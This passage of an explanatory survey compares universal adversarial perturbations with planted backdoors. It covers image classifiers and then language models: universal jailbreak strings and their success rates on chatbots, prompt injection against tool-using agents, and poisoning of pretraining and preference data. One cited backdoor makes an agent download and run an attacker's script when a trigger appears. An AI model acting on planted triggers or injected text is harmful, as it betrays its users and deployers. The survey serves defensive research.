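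Many attacks lie somewhere between a pure UAP and a pure backdoor. In another experiment on the 50-class ImageNet set, *BackWeak* relaxed the limits on how strongly the trigger could affect a clean model. The trigger's success rate on the clean teacher rose from 7% to 22%. After planting and distillation by the most common method, its success rate in the student rose from 43% to 89%, and the backdoored teacher's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.9% to 72.7%. Pang and colleagues found the same effect for single images, whereas here all images share one pattern. A trigger that already affects a clean model depends less on changes to the weights, so an attacker who wants the strongest result has little reason to keep the two methods separate.

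## Does a defence against one attack stop the other?

A UAP leaves evidence only in the altered inputs, while a backdoor usually leaves it in several places.

| Where a defender can look | UAP | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | Poisoned examples, unless the attacker changed only the code, weights or architecture |
| Finished model | Only the weaknesses that ordinary training leaves | A planted response to the trigger |
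| Inputs at inference | The perturbation | The trigger, which may be an ordinary word or object |

Filtering the training data can stop some backdoors but no universal adversarial perturbations. Defences that make a model less sensitive to altered inputs, or that check each input as it arrives, might stop both.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. Instead of lowering the loss on each image x as it stands, it lowers the loss on the worst version of x that an attacker could make within a budget:

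min over w of Σ [ max over x′ near x of L( f(x′; w), y ) ].

At each training step, the program attacks the current network to find x′, usually by taking several small gradient steps on the pixels. It then adjusts the weights w so that the network gives x′ the correct label. A trigger is also a change to the input, so one might expect a network trained this way to ignore triggers too.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a small patch to images of the target class and keeping the correct labels. They then trained two networks of the same design on this data, one normally and one adversarially.

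| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

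Adversarial training made the networks harder to fool at inference but much easier to backdoor. It also made weaker backdoor attacks practical. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger worked 89% of the time on the adversarially trained network, compared with 15% on the ordinary one.

Weng and colleagues explain this in terms of robust features. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small change can reverse, so the network relies more on the features that remain, such as a patch that always appears with the same label.

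In the linear classifier, changing every ordinary pixel by 0.1 is enough to reverse the prediction, but changing the corner pixel by 0.1 undoes only 2 points of the trigger's 20-point effect on the score. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also raised the success rate of a trigger that Weng and colleagues consider non-robust. That trigger only removed the blue from a small area, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 34% to 72%.

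The experiment used a deliberately weak attack, which left room for the success rate to rise. When the poisoned CIFAR-10 images were mislabeled instead, the trigger already worked 100% of the time on an ordinary network.

### When adversarial training does stop a backdoor

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result depends on how much adversarial training is allowed to change each pixel. This study also planted a clean-label patch in CIFAR-10. As the limit rose to 12 out of 255, the backdoor's success rate rose to 100%, in line with the earlier finding. At 16 out of 255, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. The reason for the reversal is unclear, since a change of 16 is still far too small to erase a black and white patch.

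The kind of change made to the training images also matters. One version of adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which distorts a small trigger patch. This cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 3%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. When pixels were moved at random, the trigger still worked 45% of the time at about the same clean accuracy.

When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, however, training against changes of up to 4 out of 255 in pixel values cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 5%, while training against moved pixels did not work well. Adversarial training therefore seems most useful against a backdoor when the changes used in training disrupt the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily choose the right changes.

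*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports another exception to the trade-off. In its experiments, the trigger worked every time after ordinary training on poisoned data, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the amount of poisoned data rose, the adversarially trained network's error rate reached 33% on the training set but only 6% on the test set. This suggests that the network never learned most of the poisoned examples.

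A defence against adversarial examples may leave a backdoor in place even when the trigger closely resembles a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which is where one would expect adversarial training to work best. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a backdoor of this kind on three CIFAR-10 architectures. Adversarial training made the networks much more accurate on ordinary adversarial examples but did not lower the backdoor's success rate.

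Adversarial training gives some protection against trigger-like patterns that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks for such patterns. When the training budget was small, they found patches that worked more than 70% of the time and were no larger than typical planted triggers. At the largest budget, any working patch had to be much bigger. A larger budget did not always help against triggers that change an image's general appearance, which worked 20% of the time on one network and 60% on another trained with three times the budget.

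### Searching a model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model can search it for a trigger without seeing the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced a method that many later detectors build on. It applies a pattern Δ to an image x through a mask m:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays the same, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. For each label t, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

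average of L( f(x′), t ) + λ · (sum of the mask).

The first term pushes every image towards label t, and the second keeps the pattern small. The program adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of images.

This gives one pattern size per label. The program then measures how far each size lies from the median and divides that by the typical distance. It flags a label if the result is above 2 and the pattern is smaller than the median. All six backdoored models in the main test scored above 3, and all the matching clean models scored below 2.

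The backdoored linear classifier shows why a planted trigger stands out. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, changing an ordinary pixel can lower the score by at most 0.01, so making every positive image negative takes at least 800 ordinary pixels. Raising the corner pixel alone from 0 to just over 0.4 has the same effect. The search would find this smaller change instead of the attacker's full trigger, which sets the pixel to 1.

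Neural Cleanse's search is the same calculation as making a targeted adversarial patch, except that it looks for the smallest patch that reaches a set success rate. A patch attacker usually sets the size and maximises the success rate.

A reconstructed trigger may differ from the one the attacker planted. For one face-recognition model, the reconstructed trigger was less than a tenth of the size of the real one and appeared in a different part of the image, but it still activated many of the same neurons.

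The method has several blind spots:

- **Large triggers:** On traffic signs 32 pixels wide, detection failed when the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, because its size no longer stood out.
- **Many backdoors:** Detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had their own backdoor, because small patterns were no longer unusual.
- **Triggers for one class:** If a trigger works only on images of one class, the program has to search every pair of classes.
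- **Triggers that are not fixed patterns:** Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that searches of this kind miss triggers such as a change in an image's style.

The method can also raise false alarms. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor as well as the one that did. Wang and colleagues regard this as useful, because those labels are easier to attack. But an unusually small pattern does not prove that anyone planted it.

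A model that passes the test may still be vulnerable to UAPs. The test compares the labels with one another, so a network that is equally vulnerable on every label will pass.

### Detecting backdoors with adversarial attacks

Xu and colleagues use UAPs directly in their detector, Universal Soldier. Instead of starting its search from a random pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, it starts from a targeted UAP, computed from as few as 300 images, and then shrinks it. In one backdoored network, the final pattern for the attacker's label had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8 for the other labels.

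The tests covered 240 networks, 175 of which had backdoors. According to the paper's tables, Universal Soldier found 171 of these and Neural Cleanse found 148. (The paper's conclusion gives a different total, 157 out of 160.) Neither method flagged any of the 65 clean networks.

Much of the difference came from an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. Universal Soldier found all 15 of these backdoors, and Neural Cleanse found none. A search for one fixed pattern can therefore sometimes reveal a backdoor whose trigger varies, if the search starts in the right place.

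Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, use ordinary adversarial examples instead, and need only to submit images to the suspect model. They train a separate network on a small set of clean images and make adversarial examples that nearly always fool it. They then try the same examples on the suspect model and calculate

(clean accuracy − accuracy on the adversarial examples) / clean accuracy.

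The method classifies a model as backdoored if its accuracy falls by more than a set threshold, typically 60% to 70%. Across seven attacks and three datasets, it classified between 87% and 100% of models correctly. These results use the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, so a developer who has to set it in advance may get worse results.

Fares and Nandakumar compared their detector with Cassandra, an earlier one based on universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). On traffic signs, Cassandra classified 97% to 99% of models correctly when the trigger was a visible patch or a blended picture, but did no better than guessing on four less conspicuous attacks. Fares and Nandakumar attribute these failures to Cassandra's need to learn from examples of backdoored models, so the results don't show that UAPs themselves are poor probes.

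The researchers explain their results by showing that adversarial examples for a backdoored model activate many of the same neurons as the trigger. When they tried to train backdoored networks that were not sensitive to adversarial examples, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply. They conclude that keeping a backdoor effective conflicts with making the network robust to adversarial examples.

Weng and colleagues had already trained networks that met both goals fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about half of all adversarial examples, and its backdoor worked almost every time. A detector that treats sensitivity as the sign of a backdoor might miss such a network.

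### Defences that work on UAPs or on any altered input

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, begin by measuring how a UAP changes the activity inside a network. They convert the activity of a layer's neurons into shares pₖ that add up to 1, then calculate the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is low when a few neurons dominate. Targeted UAPs barely changed the entropy in the early layers but clearly lowered it in the late ones. This fits the earlier finding that a UAP's features outweigh those of the photograph.

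Their defence fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled clean images that a program has altered to lower this entropy. The network learns to rely on more features at once. The defender doesn't need to compute any UAPs or know the attacker's target.

The new defence reduced the average success rate of targeted universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) across seven networks from 79.4% to 2.8%, while lowering clean accuracy by only about two points. With fine-tuning on ten known UAPs instead, the success rate was 22%. A strong form of adversarial training reduced the success rate as much as the new defence did, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

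These results appear to use UAPs computed before the repair. An attacker who can read the repaired weights might do better, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did after fine-tuning a network on its own UAPs. The main experiments also did not include backdoors. A planted trigger may also make a few features dominate, but the UAP results don't show that the defence would remove it.

Detectors designed for one attack often fail on the other, although a detector that checks each input seems better placed to catch both. *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors, each set to reject about 1% of clean images. NIC, designed for adversarial examples, caught 38% of images with a BadNets patch. TED, designed for backdoors, caught 51.5% of adversarial examples made by a simple method.

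Earlier work showed that NIC could detect one kind of backdoor, in which the attacker first computes the trigger from the network. Fu and colleagues suggest that NIC worked because such a trigger resembles a UAP.

Their own detector, UniGuard, follows an input through the network's layers. An altered image looks much like the original at first, but the network has to end up representing it like something else, and this change can happen at any layer. UniGuard therefore compresses each layer's output to the same length and treats the layers as a sequence, like measurements over time. It learns normal sequences from clean images alone and rejects inputs whose sequences differ too much from them.

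On CIFAR-10, UniGuard caught at least 98.7% of inputs with triggers, for five kinds of backdoor, and at least 96% of adversarial examples, for seven attacks. It rejected about 1% of clean images. When attackers designed their inputs to evade it, it caught 87% to 89% of them but rejected about 8% of clean images.

All seven inference-time attacks made a separate perturbation for each image, so these figures don't show how well UniGuard detects UAPs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will reject about 100 clean inputs for each attack it catches.

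### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's prediction on a particular image. It therefore covers any UAP or trigger within that budget, even if nobody has found it. It does not cover larger changes or show that the prediction is correct.

The linear classifier is simple to certify because changing each pixel by up to ε moves the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the backdoored classifier, that sum is 120, with 100 from the ordinary pixels and 20 from the corner. With ε = 0.02, the score can move by at most 2.4. Every clean image scores at least 3 away from zero, so every clean image is certified against changes of this size. But the trigger changes one pixel by 1, which is 50 times the limit, and still makes every positive image negative.

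Weng and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks. They used a training method that calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each number in the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget. On MNIST, 84% of test images received a certificate, but the backdoor worked 92% of the time, compared with 36% on an ordinary network.

### Backdoors that no test can find

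The detectors described so far all look for some side effect of a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a backdoor can exist without any side effect that a practical test could detect. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

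They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. A program is efficient if its running time stays practical as the model gets larger. They give two main constructions, each based on a standard cryptographic assumption.

The first method works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal prediction. Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the checker.

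The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons compute cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input. Training sets only the weights of the output layer. The dishonest firm trains the network as promised but draws the random weights from a special distribution. To anyone without the key, they look like ordinary random numbers. Detecting the difference would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

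In this construction, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding a fixed pattern k, the key, to the input x. Adding k shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The final score therefore also changes sign, and the prediction changes with it. The key is thus a planted universal perturbation, and anyone who sees the same input with and without it can recover k by subtraction and reuse it.

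The proof also limits what robustness certificates can achieve. Suppose a training method always produced a perfectly robust model, and someone planted an undetectable backdoor in it. Every input to the backdoored model would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could tell the two models apart. A valid, efficient certification method must reject the backdoored model, so it would have to reject the robust one too, because otherwise it would distinguish them.

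The result does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. Neural Cleanse and its successors find many real backdoors. The stronger construction also does not cover the deep networks in common use, where training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive that training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

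If a test can't reveal the backdoor, a developer can still try to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways.

The developer can demand proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure. The proof has to cover the random numbers, since the second construction changes only those. The developer also has to know which procedure to ask for, and many developers hire an outside firm because they don't.

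The developer can also fine-tune the model, but this can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero for every weight, whatever the loss. However, a developer who saw that training changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

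A developer can limit both universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) and backdoors by adding random noise to each input many times and averaging the model's answers. Two inputs that are close together produce almost the same average, because the noise spreads both over nearly the same region. This works regardless of how the attacker built the model. But the noise has to be much larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed can still succeed.

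Researchers have also removed backdoors in practice without identifying the trigger. SEAM does this by making a model forget and relearn its task. Gao and colleagues combined two forms of adversarial training, one that changes pixel values slightly and one that moves pixels, so that the defender would not have to guess the trigger's form. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10.

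Neither method comes with a proof, and the combined training lowered average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from about 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100. A developer who trains this way as a precaution loses accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the data.

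## How do the two attacks compare in language models?

The comparisons so far come mostly from image classifiers. Attackers can also target language models, either by searching for a fixed pattern that misleads the model or by planting a response to a trigger during training. But text changes what a pattern can be, what counts as a successful attack, and where an attacker can tamper with training.

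### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can only swap a token for a different one. The attacker therefore usually adds a short string to the input instead of spreading a faint pattern over all of it, and the budget is a number of tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary, there are more than 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps would help.

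A language model's output is also open-ended. Some attacks aim for an exact sentence, but most aim for a kind of behaviour, such as complying with requests that the model normally refuses. A person, or often another model, then has to judge each reply, so success rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Training also runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers. In the last stage, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of reply those people prefer. Anyone who publishes a web page might influence pretraining, but the later stages use smaller datasets that fewer outsiders can access.

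### Strings that work on most prompts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, define a universal trigger as a fixed sequence of tokens that makes a model give a chosen prediction when someone adds it to any input from a dataset. They describe it as a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) adapted to text. The attacker looks for the string s that minimises

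average over inputs x of L( f(s + x), t ),

where s + x is the input with the string in front and t is the attacker's target. Nobody has planted anything in the model, so "universal string" is a less confusing name.

Adding three words to the start of each positive film review cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86% to 29%. In a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word produced the answer "contradiction" for 99.4% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow. Words found using two such models worked about as well on a third. The words matched known biases in the training data, much as Tao and colleagues traced natural backdoors in image classifiers to the data those classifiers were trained on.

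Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They optimised one string on 25 such requests and tested it on 100 others. The open models Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 98% and 84% of the new requests, respectively. Strings made on open models also worked on commercial ones. When the attacker could try several strings per request, GPT-3.5 complied 87% of the time, PaLM-2 66%, GPT-4 47% and Claude 2 2%.

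*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, and worst to models trained on human preferences. Even strings made directly for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much easier to attack. These results may differ from the 2023 results partly because the paper used a more varied set of requests and had a safety model judge the replies.

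Later commercial models resist these strings much better. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the 2023 method succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. A different attack in the same comparison reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 with repeated queries, so a model that resists one method can still be vulnerable to others.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies attacks on agents, which are models that use tools such as email. The attacker hides text in something the agent will read, hoping to make it carry out an unauthorised action. The researchers optimised universal strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models.

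| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used to make the strings) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each |

These figures include only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so they overstate how well an average string transfers. All the commercial models named so far date from 2025 or earlier.

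Even on a single model, some strings are far more universal than others. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a string that worked on 93% of other prompts, although it fitted the prompt it was made for rather poorly. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 350 strings and found that the more universal ones dominated the model's internal processing more strongly just before it began its reply. The pattern held even for attempts the model refused, so it is not just a side effect of success. Zhang and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, a UAP similarly outweighs the photograph it is added to.

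### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Pretraining datasets are so large that even 0.1% of one is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual, and scattered the poisoned documents randomly through it.

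The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text, since the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of it for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

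Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study does not show that 250 documents are enough to plant any behaviour in any model. Producing gibberish is a simple goal, the largest model was small by commercial standards, and the team did not put the pretrained models through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

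Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a script the attacker controlled. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so here the larger models were easier to backdoor.

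That took far more poison than the gibberish did. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tested a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still issued the command at least occasionally. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to teach a model a complex behaviour, but probably not to make it reliable.

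### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can also work as one of the people who compare a chatbot's replies. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an attacker who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as the better one.

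The reward model was easier to corrupt than the chatbot. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 conversations, a reward model with 7 billion weights picked the safer reply 74.5% of the time on clean prompts but only 42.5% of the time with the trigger. The chatbot's backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, which would be around 2,100 conversations.

The attacker has less control here than in ordinary data poisoning, because the chatbot writes its own replies during this stage and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the training method tolerates wrong labels well, since honest people often disagree about which reply is better. They think a poisoning rate of 5% may be impractical. They also assume that nobody checks the comparisons for quality and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both steps.

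When the attack worked, the trigger unlocked harmful replies even on topics that the attacker had not poisoned. The same poisoned data did not have this effect in instruction tuning alone. Seven triggers, one of them a single token, worked about equally well on the reward model. Adding the trigger had no effect on a chatbot trained with clean data, so the weakness came from the poisoning.

### Searching for a planted trigger

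The most direct comparison between found strings and planted triggers comes from a 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 chatbots by poisoning 25% of the preference data. Teams received the models and had to find, for each one, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies to every question as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the replies to about 2,300 private test questions, giving lower scores to more harmful replies.

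| Chatbot | No string | Planted trigger | Best string found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

There were 12 valid entries. The planted triggers had a total score of −37.7, compared with −33.4 for the winning team, −29.7 for the second and −20.4 for the third. The total with no string was 12.0, so the winning team's strings lowered it about 91% as much as the planted triggers did. Most teams did much worse, and five of the twelve had totals above zero.

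One team recovered the planted trigger for chatbot 4 exactly and the one for chatbot 5 except for its final punctuation mark. But the winning string for chatbot 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger and still produced more harmful replies. It may have activated the planted behaviour in another way, or exploited a weakness that the chatbot would have had anyway. Testing the string on a chatbot without a backdoor, as *BackWeak* did with image triggers, would help settle this.

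The top two teams had help that a real attacker or defender would probably lack. All five chatbots came from the same base model, so the teams could compare them to see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. The heavy poisoning probably made those changes easier to spot. The string that beat the planted trigger is better evidence of what a search can do, because the team found it using chatbot 4's gradients rather than by comparing the chatbots.

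On the whole, planting triggers gave a stronger result than searching. The person who planted the triggers could choose almost any string and didn't need to search. The teams had to search an enormous space, and on chatbot 1 they still got a much weaker effect.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data made a backdoor possible, rather than diluting it or leaving it unchanged as in the 250-document study.

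In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

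Surprisingly, number lists can pass on a language, though this is known to happen only when both models start from the same weights. The effect of dilution is more general. Clarke and colleagues also put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". They fine-tuned a small classifier on these and on clean examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It misclassified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7". When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

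The explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Every poisoned digit has both a patch and the shape of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the network can attribute the label "7" to the shape. Clean digits of the same shapes rule that out and leave only the patch. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

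1 / ( 1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c) ).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

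The clean data has to contrast with the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. This may also explain why clean data weakened the backdoor so little in the 250-document team's fine-tuning experiments. Each of those datasets contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger, which were followed by refusals.

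The effect has limits. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists no matter how much clean data it had, and another model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The language models were small, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

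### Access, control and visibility

**Access.** To optimise an adversarial string, an attacker needs the weights of the target or a closely related model, and developers of commercial models usually keep theirs secret. This is a bigger obstacle than it was for image classifiers, where a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) computed on one architecture fooled others about half the time. An attacker can poison web text without access to the model, but has to act before training and get the text into the dataset.

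Attackers without the weights can also use ordinary language. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and refine universal messages by trial and error, using only the target's replies. These succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for universal strings made with gradients. On GPT-5 itself, the messages succeeded 4.7% of the time, and never on a type of task left out of the search. So the best text equivalent of a UAP may be a persuasive message written without gradients.

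**Control.** A universal string mostly switches on a general behaviour. Wallace and colleagues point out that no single string can force a good language model to write one particular sentence after every input, because the model continues from whatever the user wrote. They aimed for similar content instead. Zou and colleagues did get exact sentences, 88% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but optimised a new string for each one. (An image gives the attacker finer control, as AnyDoor's border showed.)

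A backdoor attacker can choose both the trigger and a specific response, such as one fixed command. The model can also learn to distinguish the trigger from similar strings. In another experiment from the 250-document study, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking strings rarely did.

Optimised strings usually look like random fragments of words and code, so a filter can look for them. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes universal strings that look natural to people, although they target older classifiers.

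A planted trigger can be part of the user's own request. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which the company's staff might type every day. These paths worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to insert. On ordinary prompts without a trigger, the agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

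The backdoor determines how easily an inspector could find the poisoned data. Documents that end in gibberish are conspicuous. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like routine technical notes, though each contained the attacker's command, which a filter could search for if the developer knew it. In the German experiment, each poisoned example was just a greeting from Michael and a list of numbers.

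## Do attacks on language models survive later training and new versions?

A language model goes through more rounds of training than most image classifiers. After pretraining, the developer applies instruction tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning, which makes the model's successful attempts at tasks more likely. Customers may then fine-tune the model, and the developer eventually replaces it with a new version. Each step changes the weights, so each could remove a planted behaviour or stop a universal string from working. Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors from image classifiers but not others, so researchers have to test the effect of each stage.

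### Poisoned pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion weights, from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the training text. They then gave the models clean instruction tuning and preference training. Three attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its (possibly private) prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour a product or state a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas.

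Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the clean training. The gibberish attack survived best. Some poisoned models wrote gibberish every time the trigger appeared, and all of them behaved normally without it. The attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Few success rates from before the clean training are available for comparison, because a model fresh from pretraining can't yet hold a conversation.

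The attack on harmful requests did not last. When given the trigger, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones, though their replies often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn the behaviour. Another possible reason is that the attacker's harmful requests came from the same public collection as the safety training data, so the clean training taught the models to refuse the kind of request the attacker had used.

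Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned command-line agents through a longer series of clean stages, ending with reinforcement learning. The table gives attack success rates with the file-path trigger, over 32 attempts per prompt and for a single attempt.

| Model size and measure | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
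| 4 billion, any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, any of 32 attempts | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 1.7 billion, single attempt | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |

Instruction tuning made the backdoor much stronger, even though the tuning data was clean. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had learned the attacker's rule in pretraining but had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands.

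The last two stages had little effect, but they were short, and longer ones might have had more. For the largest model, preference training took 25 minutes and reinforcement learning took nine hours, compared with four and a half days for pretraining.

### Safety training

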